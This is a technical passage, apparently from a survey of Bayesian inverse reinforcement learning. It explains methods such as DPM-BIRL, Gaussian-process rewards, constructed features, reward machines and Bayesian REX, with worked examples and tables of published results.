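Choi and Kim published their alternative, DPM-BIRL, in 2012. It combines Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process mixture, a model with no upper limit on the number of clusters. The model assumes that M trajectories arise as follows:

1. Each trajectory belongs to a cluster. Given the clusters of the other M − 1 trajectories, it joins an existing cluster with probability n/(M − 1 + α), where n is the number of other trajectories in that cluster. It founds a new one with probability α/(M − 1 + α).
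2. Each cluster has a linear reward, and each feature weight comes from a normal distribution.
3. The actions in a trajectory follow the softmax likelihood under its cluster's reward, with the same β for everyone.

Statisticians call the first rule the Chinese restaurant process because it resembles the way customers might choose tables, usually preferring crowded ones but sometimes starting a new one. The concentration parameter α controls how often a new cluster starts. With α = 1, the rule produces an average of 4.0 clusters for 30 trajectories and 6.3 for 300.

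The sampler alternates between reassigning trajectories and updating rewards. To reassign a trajectory, it proposes a cluster by the first rule, ignoring the trajectory's actions. If it proposes a new cluster, it draws a reward for it from the prior. It then accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, P(trajectory | proposed reward) / P(trajectory | current reward)).

Suppose there are six trips and the sampler has to reassign the one with two overtakings. Three of the other trips are in the fast cluster and two are in the cautious cluster, and α = 1. The sampler proposes the fast cluster with probability 3/6, the cautious one with probability 2/6 and a new one with probability 1/6. If the trip is now in the cautious cluster, the sampler always accepts a proposed move to the fast one, because the move raises the probability of the trip's actions from 0.0125 to 0.0925. It accepts a proposed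 move back 14 per cent of the time. The chance that it accepts a new cluster depends on the reward drawn for that cluster. A reward that favours overtaking by 0.7 gives the actions a probability of 0.148, higher than in the fast cluster, while one that favours staying behind by 4 gives them a probability of only 0.0003.

If everything else stays fixed, repeating this step places the trip in each cluster with a frequency proportional to the cluster's size times the likelihood. For a new cluster, α replaces the size, and the likelihood is averaged over the prior. Suppose the difference between the two Q-values has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

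| Cluster | Size or α | Likelihood of the trip | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 0.0925 | 0.277 | 73% |
| Cautious | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 7% |
| New | 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 20% |

DPM-BIRL gives a one-in-five probability that this driver is of a third kind, whereas EM with two clusters could only divide the probability between the two known kinds.

### Updating the rewards and transferring them

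For each cluster, the sampler then proposes a new reward

r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇log f(r) + τε.

Here f(r) is the prior times the likelihood of the cluster's trajectories, τ is a step size and ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The middle term moves the proposal towards higher values of f(r), using the slope from Choi and Kim's MAP method. Suppose a cluster contains nine overtakings and three decisions to stay behind, but its current reward makes the two actions equally good. The slope is then 3, so with τ = 0.5 the proposals centre on a reward that favours overtaking by 0.375, compared with the 1.1 that fits the data best ignoring the prior.

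Because the sampler proposes uphill moves more often than the moves back, the acceptance probability needs a correction:

min(1, f(r*) g(r*,r) / (f(r) g(r,r*))),

where g(x,y) is the probability density of proposing y from x. Without it, the walk would spend too much time near the peaks. The published formula for g has the wrong sign in front of the slope, so anyone implementing the method should derive g from the proposal rule.

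The sampler plans once for every reward it proposes. With α = 1, it proposes one new cluster per sweep on average, however many trajectories there are. A sweep over 30 trips in three clusters therefore takes about four planning steps. This helps explain why DPM-BIRL converged much faster than EM in Choi and Kim's timing test.

The stored samples also help with a new trajectory X. Before seeing it, the observer expects it to have the reward of cluster k with probability n_k/(M + α), and a fresh reward from the prior with probability α/(M + α). Choi and Kim weight these possibilities by the likelihood of X and average the rewards. To avoid further sampling, they replace the whole prior with one reward r̂, the MAP reward for X alone:

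E[r | X] ≈ (1/Z) × [α P(X | r̂) r̂ + (1/N) Σ n_k P(X | r_k) r_k], where the sum runs over the clusters in all N samples.

If the trip with two overtakings is the new one, the MAP reward from that trip alone favours overtaking by 0.51, and adding the five earlier trips raises the estimate to 1.29. The shortcut exaggerates the chance of a new kind of driver because r̂ is fitted to the same trip it is used to assess. The trip's likelihood under r̂ is 0.146, almost twice the prior average of 0.076, which raises the probability of a new kind of driver from 20 to 33 per cent.

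### Grid, highway and Mario

Choi and Kim first tested DPM-BIRL on an 8 by 8 grid with 16 feature weights and three different rewards. With few trajectories per reward, neither DPM-BIRL nor EM grouped the trajectories well, and both performed about as well as separate inference. With more trajectories, both performed better than separate inference, and DPM-BIRL did significantly better than EM even when EM had the correct number of clusters.

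The highway test had three simulated drivers. One drove fast in the left lane, one drove fast in the right lane, and the third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. The table gives averages and standard errors over ten data sets.

| Method | Value loss | Clusters found | Value loss on a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
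| EM, up to 3 clusters | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.2 | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
| EM, up to 6 clusters | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.1 | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.3 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 3.1 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

Pooling trajectories from different drivers can greatly increase the loss. EM with up to three clusters found only 2.2 on average, so it often merged different drivers, and it lost almost nine times as much value as separate inference. With up to six clusters, EM grouped the trajectories nearly as well as DPM-BIRL. Its average loss of 0.89 is uncertain and probably reflects a few runs that got stuck at a poor solution, so DPM-BIRL's advantage over it may be due as much to the search as to the model. DPM-BIRL's improvement over separate inference, from 0.52 to 0.35, is smaller but better established.

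The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three trajectories from each of four players: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and a "speedy Gonzales" who avoided both coins and enemies. DPM-BIRL found five clusters. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and split the enemy killer's between two clusters. The rewards made sense. The coin collector's, for example, had a weight of 1.00 for coins and −0.81 for killing enemies. EM mixed up the players more, even after 100 restarts. Because the state space was too large for planning and Choi and Kim had only a simulator, they used relative entropy IRL, a model-free method. The test therefore supports the clustering more than the Bayesian likelihood.

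### Subgoals within one demonstration

DPM-BIRL assumes that the reward stays fixed within a trajectory, as do the methods of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf and of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. A driver who first hurries to a petrol station and then heads home breaks this assumption. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) instead applies the Chinese restaurant process to single state-action pairs. Each group of pairs has a subgoal, a single state with a fixed positive reward, and all other states have zero reward.

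They also assume that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal, so only visited states can be subgoals. The algorithm plans once for each visited state and stores the Q-values. It then alternates between assigning each action to a group and drawing a new subgoal for each group, without planning again. Under the paper's model, the probability of a subgoal should be proportional to its prior times the product of the probabilities of the group's actions, but the printed formula has a sum in place of the product.

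In one experiment on a 20 by 20 grid, the demonstrator visited four subgoals and returned to its starting point. Michini and How's method recovered all four subgoals, while three methods that assume a single reward, including Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method, failed to converge. On data from a single reward, Michini and How's method matched the others. It took 15.3 seconds to prepare and 0.21 seconds per iteration, so its roughly 20 iterations brought the total to about 20 seconds. The 2007 method took 0.56 seconds to prepare and 3.27 seconds per iteration, and needed about 100 iterations, for a total of roughly five and a half minutes.

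However, this form of reward is very restricted. A subgoal can represent a state the demonstrator is trying to reach, but not a cautious driver's preference for keeping away from other cars. The model also ignores the order of the actions, so it does not learn which subgoal comes next. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) still uses the Chinese restaurant process to divide robot demonstrations into skills, but gives each skill constraints as well as a subgoal.

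| Design | What shares a reward | Number of rewards | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, first model | One demonstration | One per demonstration | For every sampled reward |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | A cluster of trajectories | Chosen in advance | Repeatedly for every cluster, in every round |
| Choi and Kim | A cluster of trajectories | Inferred | For every proposed reward |
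| Michini and How | A group of single actions | Inferred | Once for each visited state |

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, also let the reward change within a trajectory, but take the order of steps into account. A small neural network with a memory uses the history to estimate which of several rewards is active at each step. On recordings of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth, the model identified three aims: seeking water, returning home and exploring. It predicted the mice's behaviour better than an earlier switching method. The user must choose the number of rewards, and the method returns a single estimate of each rather than a probability distribution.

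### Noise mistaken for a different aim

DPM-BIRL also uses one β for all demonstrators. Suppose a learner has the fast driver's aims but overtakes only 60 per cent of the time. With β fixed at 1, the model can fit this behaviour only with a weaker preference for overtaking (0.4 instead of 2), so it may put the learner in a separate cluster.

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, separate the two explanations by combining every reward with each of several noise levels. All rewards in their model have the same overall size, so a difference in consistency cannot be mistaken for a difference in scale. They prove that sufficiently long trajectories then determine both the rewards and the noise levels. They applied the method to 140 autumn journeys by 79 white storks, and a model with four rewards and three noise levels scored better on a standard model-comparison criterion than every model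 with a single noise level. The proof does not cover this case, because with 7,893 map cells it requires trajectories of about 189,000 steps, and the storks' journeys averaged 74 daily steps. Trajectories as long as the proof requires may not be necessary, and much shorter ones were enough in simulations. Like EM, the method estimates one reward per group without a posterior.

### Recent posteriors over several rewards

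Fewer papers keep a full posterior. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers a separate reward for each interacting agent and how much each agent cares about the others. One of its two methods first computes a posterior over policies and then derives the rewards from it, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's second model does.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) presents the most direct successor to DPM-BIRL. Its results show that trajectories can reveal which experts share a reward without determining that reward. On a 10 by 10 grid of coloured objects, the sampler sorted 20 trajectories from two kinds of expert perfectly but estimated their rewards poorly. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the average distance between the true and estimated vectors was 1.36,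 close to the 1.41 between perpendicular vectors.

With three kinds of expert, the grouping was much worse. It scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because different rewards often led to similar paths. The result also depended on how long the sampler ran. With two kinds of expert, the sampler found three clusters after 300 sweeps in one set of runs, and the correct two after 500 sweeps in the main experiment.

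Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler still plans for every candidate reward. Splitting the trajectories among eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast, but the score for two kinds of expert fell from 0.80 to 0.14. The processors changed their copies of each reward independently, and the program then mistook the copies for different clusters.

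## Why the early methods stayed small: linear rewards, finite states, repeated planning

Early Bayesian IRL was limited to small problems partly because it had to plan again for every candidate reward. Most of the algorithms also assumed a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, and on larger problems they usually assumed a reward linear in features chosen in advance. Researchers tried to relax these assumptions one at a time.

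### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for standing at a locked door with the key, and nothing otherwise. The observer has two features, "has key" and "at door", each equal to 1 or 0, and looks for a linear reward:

R = c + w₁ × (has key) + w₂ × (at door)

The reward must be 0 when the agent has no key and is not at the door, so c = 0. It must also be 0 when the agent has the key but is elsewhere, so w₁ = 0, and when the agent is at the door without the key, so w₂ = 0. But then the reward for having the key at the door is also 0, so no weights can reward only that combination.

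The least-squares fit sets c to −0.25 and both weights to 0.5. The fitted reward is 0.75 with the key at the door, 0.25 with only one of the two, and −0.25 with neither. An agent that plans with this reward may well behave like the expert in the original building, fetching the key and going to the door. In a building without a key, it still goes to the door and waits there, although this earns nothing under the true reward.

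The 2007 form, which gives each state its own reward, does not have this problem, because "has the key and is at the door" is itself a state. A linear reward can also express the conjunction if someone adds it as a third feature, but it is hard to know which conjunctions to add. Ten yes-or-no features allow 59,048 of them, since each feature can be included as it is, negated, or left out.

Researchers accepted the restriction to linear rewards because a linear reward with ten features has only ten unknown weights, however many states there are. The weights also carry over to a new map, unlike a list of rewards for the cells of the old one. As long as the policy stays the same, its value is linear in the weights, so a sampler that has the policy's feature expectations can update the value of a state for new weights with one multiplication per feature.

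### Gaussian-process rewards

In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a flexible function of the features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. In their method, each point is a list of feature values and the function is the reward. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the rewards at two points x and y are related:

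k(x,y) = b × exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²), summing over all features i

The number b is the overall variance of the rewards, and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If λᵢ is 0, two states that differ only in feature i must have the same reward. If λᵢ is large, their rewards can be quite different.

The algorithm stores reward values u at a limited set of "inducing points" and interpolates the reward everywhere else. It searches for the values u and relevances λ that together maximise the sum of two scores. One score is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which Levine and colleagues compute from the softened Q-values of the maximum-entropy model. The other is the log-probability of u under the Gaussian process, which up to a constant is

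−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K|,

where K is the table of kernel values between the inducing points. The first term penalises rewards that differ more than the kernel leads one to expect, and the second favours kernels with few relevant features.

The key and door example shows how the two terms work together. Suppose the inducing points are the four combinations of the two features, and b = 1. For the conjunction reward, which is 1 in one state and 0 in the others, the log-probability is −0.5 if both relevances are 4, but −50.5 if both are 0.1. For a reward of 0 in all four states, the log-probability is higher with the low relevances (4.7) than with the high ones (0.04). The method therefore treats features as relevant only if doing so improves the fit to the demonstrations enough.

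This preference for simplicity can break the method, because the score grows without limit as the relevances approach 0 and all the rewards shrink to 0. Levine and colleagues prevent this with an extra prior that penalises inducing points whose rewards almost determine each other.

They tested the method on "objectworld", a 32 by 32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects. The reward was positive in cells both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. Sixteen demonstrations of eight steps each, or 128 observed actions on a grid of 1,024 cells, were enough for the learned rewards to lead to policies as good as those from the true reward. A linear maximum-entropy method did consistently worse, as did FIRL, an earlier method that builds features but assumes a faultless expert.

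The highway test is closer to an ordinary task. The driver goes as fast as possible, but never exceeds twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. High speed is bad only near police, so the reward has the same structure as in the key and door example. When the observer could use features that sorted distances into bins, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than the other methods on the roads where it had learned, but much better on new roads. This suggests that the other methods had found rewards that fitted the original traffic without capturing the driver's actual objective. The results were similar with human demonstrations.

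Levine and colleagues say they chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and would expect the maximum-entropy method to do about as well if someone already had good linear features. Their search returns one best-fitting reward and can stop at a local peak, so they restarted it from several random points when they used a more complicated kernel. They suggest using the Gaussian process's variance to plan cautiously in unfamiliar states or to ask for more demonstrations, but they did not try this.

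Each step of the search inverts the table K, which takes about n³ operations for n inducing points. That is about a billion operations if every cell of a 32 by 32 grid is an inducing point, compared with 262,000 for 64 points. Using few inducing points therefore greatly reduces the work of inverting K, but the algorithm must still compute the Q-values of all the states at every step.

### Features built from conjunctions

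A Gaussian process can represent the police rule, but not in a form people can read. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) kept the linear reward but let the algorithm build its features. The user supplies simple yes-or-no features, such as "less than 3 cells from a red object". The algorithm joins these features, or their negations, with "and", and assigns a weight to each conjunction.

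The prior over conjunctions is the Indian buffet process, a relative of the Chinese restaurant process that lets each simple feature join several conjunctions. The m-th simple feature joins an existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier features in it, and starts a random number of new conjunctions with mean α/m. With α = 1 and 128 simple features, the process creates an average of 5.4 conjunctions, although vastly more are possible. An additional prior lets the algorithm exclude a simple feature from all conjunctions.

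Choi and Kim tested this on an objectworld with four colours. The true reward was 1 near both of the first two colours, −2 near the first colour only, and 0 elsewhere. Their algorithm found four features, compared with 21 for FIRL:

| Weight | Learned feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | Near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
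| 0.51 | At least 9 cells from colour 3 |

The first two rows have the right structure. The last two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. Because of them, the ratio of the penalty for being near only colour 1 to the reward for being near both colours is 1.3 when colour 3 is far away and 2.2 when it is close. The true ratio is 2. These errors are easy to find because the features are explicit, and a user could remove colour 3 and rerun the algorithm.

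When the expert was optimal, the method did about as well as the Gaussian process. It did better when the expert acted at random a fifth of the time, and slightly worse on the highway.

A test on real drivers gives some idea of how much the linear restriction hurts performance in practice. Choi and Kim compared their method with linear methods on 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis, over a network of 20,531 road segments. The linear methods used all the simple features, such as speed limit, road type and angle of turn.

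| Method | Turns predicted | Route matched |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy, linear | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| MAP reward, linear | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Constructed features, posterior mean | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Constructed features improved on the linear MAP reward by 1.3 points for turns and 1.8 for routes, though given the standard errors, the gain for routes could be due to chance. Six of the nine features the algorithm found were single simple features or their negations, and the most heavily penalised of these was a hard left turn. The clearest conjunction penalised turning off a highway except by a soft right, which is how drivers take an exit ramp. These drivers' preferences therefore seem to have been nearly linear in the features Choi and Kim supplied. The restriction to linear rewards matters far more for tasks such as the police rule.

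Building features also requires more planning. With 128 simple features and four conjunctions, one sweep of the sampler considers up to about 1,300 changes, and each one that alters the reward requires recomputing the Q-values.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The key-and-door reward works only if the state records whether the agent has the key. If the state is just a position on a map, the right reward for a position can depend on what happened earlier. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers a reward machine, which is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them and assigning rewards. For example, a machine might record whether the agent has picked up coffee and give a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. Combining the machine's memory state with the ordinary state gives an MDP to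 which the usual softmax likelihood applies.

There is no obvious way to average two machines, so Topper and colleagues search for the MAP machine. In a small grid with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2, the noisy expert earned an average of 1.37 per episode, and an agent trained on the inferred machine earned 2.0. But this took 30,000 observed steps and three searches through 10,000 candidate machines each, and every candidate required planning. The user also had to specify the number of memory states and the possible reward values. Even three memory states, three kinds of observation and two reward values allow about ten million machines.

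### Too many states for a table

The early algorithms store a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰ states. Storing one eight-byte number per state takes 80 gigabytes, and a complete table of transition probabilities for a single action would have 10²⁰ entries. In the adventure games of Ramachandran and Amir, 30 yes-or-no facts would produce more than a billion states. Images have far too many states for any table, since a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

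Continuous quantities must be divided into intervals before they can be stored in a table. Michini gives the example of a simplified quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, that moves only up, down and sideways. Its state has six variables: two positions, an angle, and the rate at which each changes. With intervals of one centimetre for position and 11.25 degrees for angle, and matching intervals for the rates, a space of one metre by one metre requires over 10¹⁰ states. Halving every interval would multiply this number by 64.

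Even with a larger computer, the observer would have too little data. A record of 5,000 steps covers at most 5,000 states, so nearly all of the 10¹⁰ rewards would keep their prior distribution. The observer needs to use evidence about one state to estimate similar ones. Shared feature weights and Gaussian processes make this possible for rewards.

The values of states also need a compact form. Michini shows that this is possible in principle. On a 40 by 40 grid, a Gaussian process fitted to 16 of the 1,600 state values reproduced the whole value function with an average error of 3.5 per cent. However, those values were already known, whereas an IRL algorithm first has to compute them for each candidate reward.

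*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids the table differently, by approximating the reward only near the demonstrated path. The expert's path then needs to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. However, this approximation cannot use the fact that the expert rejected a completely different route.

### Why recordings do not replace a model

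The Bellman equation for Q* averages the value of the next state over the transition probabilities. Without these probabilities, a planner cannot compute the average, even when the reward is known.

A model-free method learns Q-values from experience instead. One example is Q-learning, which Ramachandran and Amir used for one of their simulated experts. After taking action a in state s and reaching s′, the learner moves its estimate of Q*(s,a) part of the way towards R(s) plus γ times the highest estimated Q-value in s′. Over many repetitions, averaging over actual outcomes replaces the sum over transition probabilities, so the learner doesn't need a table of those probabilities. It must still try the different actions many times, in the real environment or in a simulator.

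A recording of an expert contains only the actions the expert chose. The softmax likelihood also depends on the Q-values of the other available actions, because they appear in the normalising sum. Suppose the cleaning robot moves from the hall to the dock, where the reward is 1, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. If staying put would have left it in the hall, staying has a Q-value of 8.1 and moving has a Q-value of 9, so the robot moves with probability 0.71. If the floor slopes so that a robot that stays put rolls to the dock, the recording is the same, but both actions have the same Q-value under every possible reward. The robot's choice then provides no evidence about its goal.

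One can estimate transition probabilities by counting how often each outcome followed an action. But for an action that never occurs in the recording, the estimate is zero divided by zero. Bajgar and colleagues describe avoiding this by evaluating the prior only for state-action pairs that do occur, but the observer then learns nothing about the other pairs.

They show the consequence on a 3 by 3 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and the cell between them has a reward of −30. The expert takes four moves around this cell instead of two through it. An observer who knows what each action does can infer that the cell has a low reward, although no demonstration enters it. A model-free method estimated the cell's reward as no lower than that of most other cells. A version that used the transition probabilities corrected the error.

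The more thorough solution is to put a prior on the transition probabilities and infer them together with the reward. Bajgar and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this. Where the recording doesn't determine the transition probabilities, the result depends on the prior. This approach also adds many unknowns. With 144 states, four actions and no restrictions on where each action can lead, there are 82,368 independent transition probabilities. An algorithm of the 2007 type would have to repeat the planning step for every proposed change to them.

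### The cost of repeated planning

An early sampler's computing time is roughly the number of rewards it proposes multiplied by the time each planning step takes. Both factors grow with the number of states.

Policy iteration has to find the value of every state under a policy, which means solving a system with one equation per state. The standard method takes about |S|³ operations for |S| states. With 1,000 states that is a billion operations, or one second on a computer that performs a billion per second. A million proposals would then take more than 11 days, even if each needed only one such calculation. With 10,000 states they would take about 32 years.

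These figures overestimate the computation needed for many problems. PolicyWalk reuses its old policy when it can, and value iteration avoids solving the equations exactly. If each of four actions leads to at most four states, one round of value iteration over 1,000 states takes about 16,000 operations. With γ = 0.99, reducing the initial error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 687 rounds, or 11 million operations. That is about a hundredth of what the exact solution requires, but it is still a lot of computation for each proposal.

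The sampler also needs far more proposals than the number of samples wanted, because successive samples are nearly the same. PolicyWalk changes one state's reward by one small step at a time. A random walk needs about 20² = 400 steps to cross a range 20 steps wide, and with 144 states, only one proposal in 144 changes a given state's reward. Crossing the range therefore takes about 57,600 proposals, even if the sampler accepts all of them.

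Statisticians measure this waste by the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would give an equally accurate average. If the correlation between samples is multiplied by ρ with each step of separation, N samples have an effective sample size of N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.999, a million samples have an effective sample size of about 500.

Bajgar and colleagues measured the effect on grids of three sizes by comparing PolicyWalk with a version that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to make longer moves. On the smallest grid, they drew a million samples with PolicyWalk but 1,000 with the Hamiltonian version, because PolicyWalk's samples were much more correlated.

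| States | PolicyWalk, seconds per effective sample | Hamiltonian version, seconds per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 |

With 16 times as many states, PolicyWalk took 287 times as long per effective sample, and the Hamiltonian version took 23 times as long. On the largest grid, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and the Hamiltonian version about five hours. Better sampling therefore saves much of the computing time, but 144 states is still a tiny problem. If PolicyWalk's time kept growing at the rate between the last two rows, a grid of 576 cells would take it almost two hours per effective sample.

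When an environment is too complex for exact planning, each planning step is a complete reinforcement-learning run. If one run takes an hour, 1,000 proposals take six weeks and a million take 114 years.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

Most of PolicyWalk's computation goes to states far from any demonstration. In 2012, Michini and How reduced the number of proposals by making the sampler concentrate on states similar to those the expert visited.

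Their sampler gives each state a relevance between 0 and 1, based on its distance from the demonstrated states. It picks a state at random and keeps it with probability equal to its relevance, otherwise picking again. It then proposes a change to that state's reward in the same way as PolicyWalk. All rewards start at their most probable value under the prior, and those of states far from the demonstrated ones hardly ever change.

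They also added a "cooling schedule", which raises the ratio in the acceptance rule to a power that grows during the run. In their test, the power started at 25. At that power, a proposal with 90 per cent of the current posterior probability has a 7 per cent chance of being accepted, compared with 90 per cent in PolicyWalk. The walk therefore climbs towards a peak and stays near it.

Michini reports that on the five-room grid, PolicyWalk's count of mismatched expert actions levelled off after about 600 proposals. With cooling alone, the count levelled off about three times as fast, at the same number of mismatches. With both cooling and relevance, it levelled off about ten times as fast, at roughly half as many mismatches, or around 250. The expert's random actions can explain about that many.

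The method is much better at finding a good reward, but not at estimating the posterior. About sixty proposals are too few to explore a distribution over 225 rewards, and a walk that stays near a peak does not produce the posterior mean. Focusing on relevant states would not by itself bias the sampler in the long run, as long as the reward of every state had some chance of changing. In a short run, however, the rewards of distant states stay at their starting value, so the samples show too little uncertainty about states for which there is almost no evidence.

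The width of the relevant area also matters. With the narrower of Michini's two settings, a cell next to the expert's path has almost no relevance unless the expert also visited it, while the wider setting gives it substantial relevance. The narrower setting levelled off sooner but fitted the demonstrations less well, possibly because a path also contains evidence about the cells beside it, as the detour around the obstacle in the 3 by 3 grid shows.

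Every proposal in this method still requires planning over the whole state space. For the subgoal model, in which each group of actions aims at a single state, one solution in Michini's thesis is real-time dynamic programming. It plans only over the demonstrated states and their neighbours, simulates the resulting policy, adds any new states the simulation reaches, and repeats until no new ones appear. On large grids, this was at least ten times as fast as planning over every state.

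For the quadrotor, Michini dropped planning altogether. The likelihood of an action instead depends on how close it is to what a simple controller would do to reach the subgoal:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β × ‖a − a_c‖²)

Here g is the subgoal and a_c is the controller's action. A person moved a switched-off quadrotor through the air by hand, the algorithm found four subgoals in the recording, and a real quadrotor flew through them. The whole process took about ten seconds. The method works because a controller can easily steer toward a point. For a reward that trades off speed, comfort and distance from other cars, someone would have to build a good controller for every candidate reward, which requires solving the planning problem each time.

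### How the limits compound

Relaxing one assumption usually left the others in place, and often increased the computation they required. In the 2007 form, the earlier problem with 10¹⁰ states has 10¹⁰ unknown rewards, and changing each of them once would take 10¹⁰ proposals. Ten linear features reduce the unknowns to ten, but each planning step must still cover all the states. If a computer could update a billion states per second, the 687 rounds of value iteration for each proposal would take almost two hours, so 10,000 proposals would take more than two years.

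If ten features cannot express the reward, a Gaussian process with 500 inducing points can be more flexible, but it raises the number of unknowns back to 500. If the reward depends on the past, a reward machine with three memory states triples the number of states. If the transition probabilities are unknown, each planning step becomes a reinforcement-learning run, which requires a simulator.

These limits apply to the early algorithms. Since 2020, researchers have developed methods that use neural networks instead of tables and do not repeat planning for every candidate reward.

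## 2020 to 2025: approximate posteriors without repeated planning

Three methods published between 2020 and 2023 avoid planning again for every candidate reward. Bayesian REX uses a likelihood that doesn't require Q-values, AVRIL learns a single set of Q-values together with the reward, and KD-BIRL plans in advance for a few known rewards.

### Rankings instead of Q-values

Bayesian REX needs to know which demonstrations are better than others. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed it from an earlier version by two of them, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019). If someone ranks trajectory B above trajectory A, the likelihood of that ranking is

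P(B above A | R) = exp(β R(B)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))],

where R(A) is the sum of the rewards of all the states in A. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the cleaning robot spends nine of ten steps at the dock in one recording and three of ten in another. If each step at the dock earns 0.2 and steps in the hall earn nothing, the totals are 1.8 and 0.6. With β = 1, an observer using this reward ranks the first recording higher 77 per cent of the time. If each step at the dock earns −0.2 instead, the figure is 23 per cent. The recordings stay the same for every candidate reward, so computing the totals takes only addition, without transition probabilities or a simulator.

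Brown and colleagues applied this to Atari video games, where each state consists of four successive screen images. They first trained a neural network to compress a state into 64 numbers, φ(s), by training it jointly on several tasks, such as predicting the next state, inferring the player's action, estimating how many steps separate two states, reconstructing the image and predicting the rankings. They then froze all but the network's last layer, which made the reward linear in the learned features: R(s) = w·φ(s). The sampler explored only the 64 weights in w.

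The total reward of a trajectory is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of its feature values, which the computer calculates once. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, each proposal takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, however long the games last. On a laptop without a graphics processor, the sampler generated 100,000 reward functions from 66 ranked pairs in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues estimated that a single sample by the 2007 method would take more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a powerful graphics card, so 100,000 samples would take over a century.

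But these samples are not independent. The usual proposal moves each weight by only about 0.005, then rescales the weight vector to length 1. If the posterior were nearly flat, 200,000 steps would give an effective sample size of only about 80. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that the chain mixes rapidly.

They then trained two policies for each game, one on the posterior mean reward and one on the MAP reward. They compared these with T-REX, which fits a single reward to the same rankings, and GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The table gives average game scores.

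| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both rewards led to better play than the best demonstration in every game. Rankings make this possible because they show what counts as improvement, whereas GAIL can only imitate the demonstrations. The results do not show whether the mean or the MAP reward is better, because an appendix prints the same scores with the two labels swapped. The rankings came from the true game scores, so all 66 were correct, which is unlikely with human judges.

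### What rankings and frozen features leave out

In a test on small grids, Bayesian REX's performance depended heavily on the number of ranked trajectories. Brown and colleagues used 100 random 6 by 6 grids with four features, where ordinary Bayesian IRL is feasible. With 20 ranked random trajectories, Bayesian REX lost 0.006 in value, about the same as the 0.009 lost by Bayesian IRL with 20 optimal demonstrations. With only two ranked trajectories, which provide a single comparison, Bayesian REX lost 1.8, while Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations lost 0.04.

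When Bayesian REX and Bayesian IRL had only optimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX had to create rankings by placing the demonstrations above random behaviour. With 30 demonstrations, its loss was 0.034, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian IRL. A ranking compares only the recorded trajectories, while the Q-values in Bayesian IRL contain information about every alternative the expert rejected.

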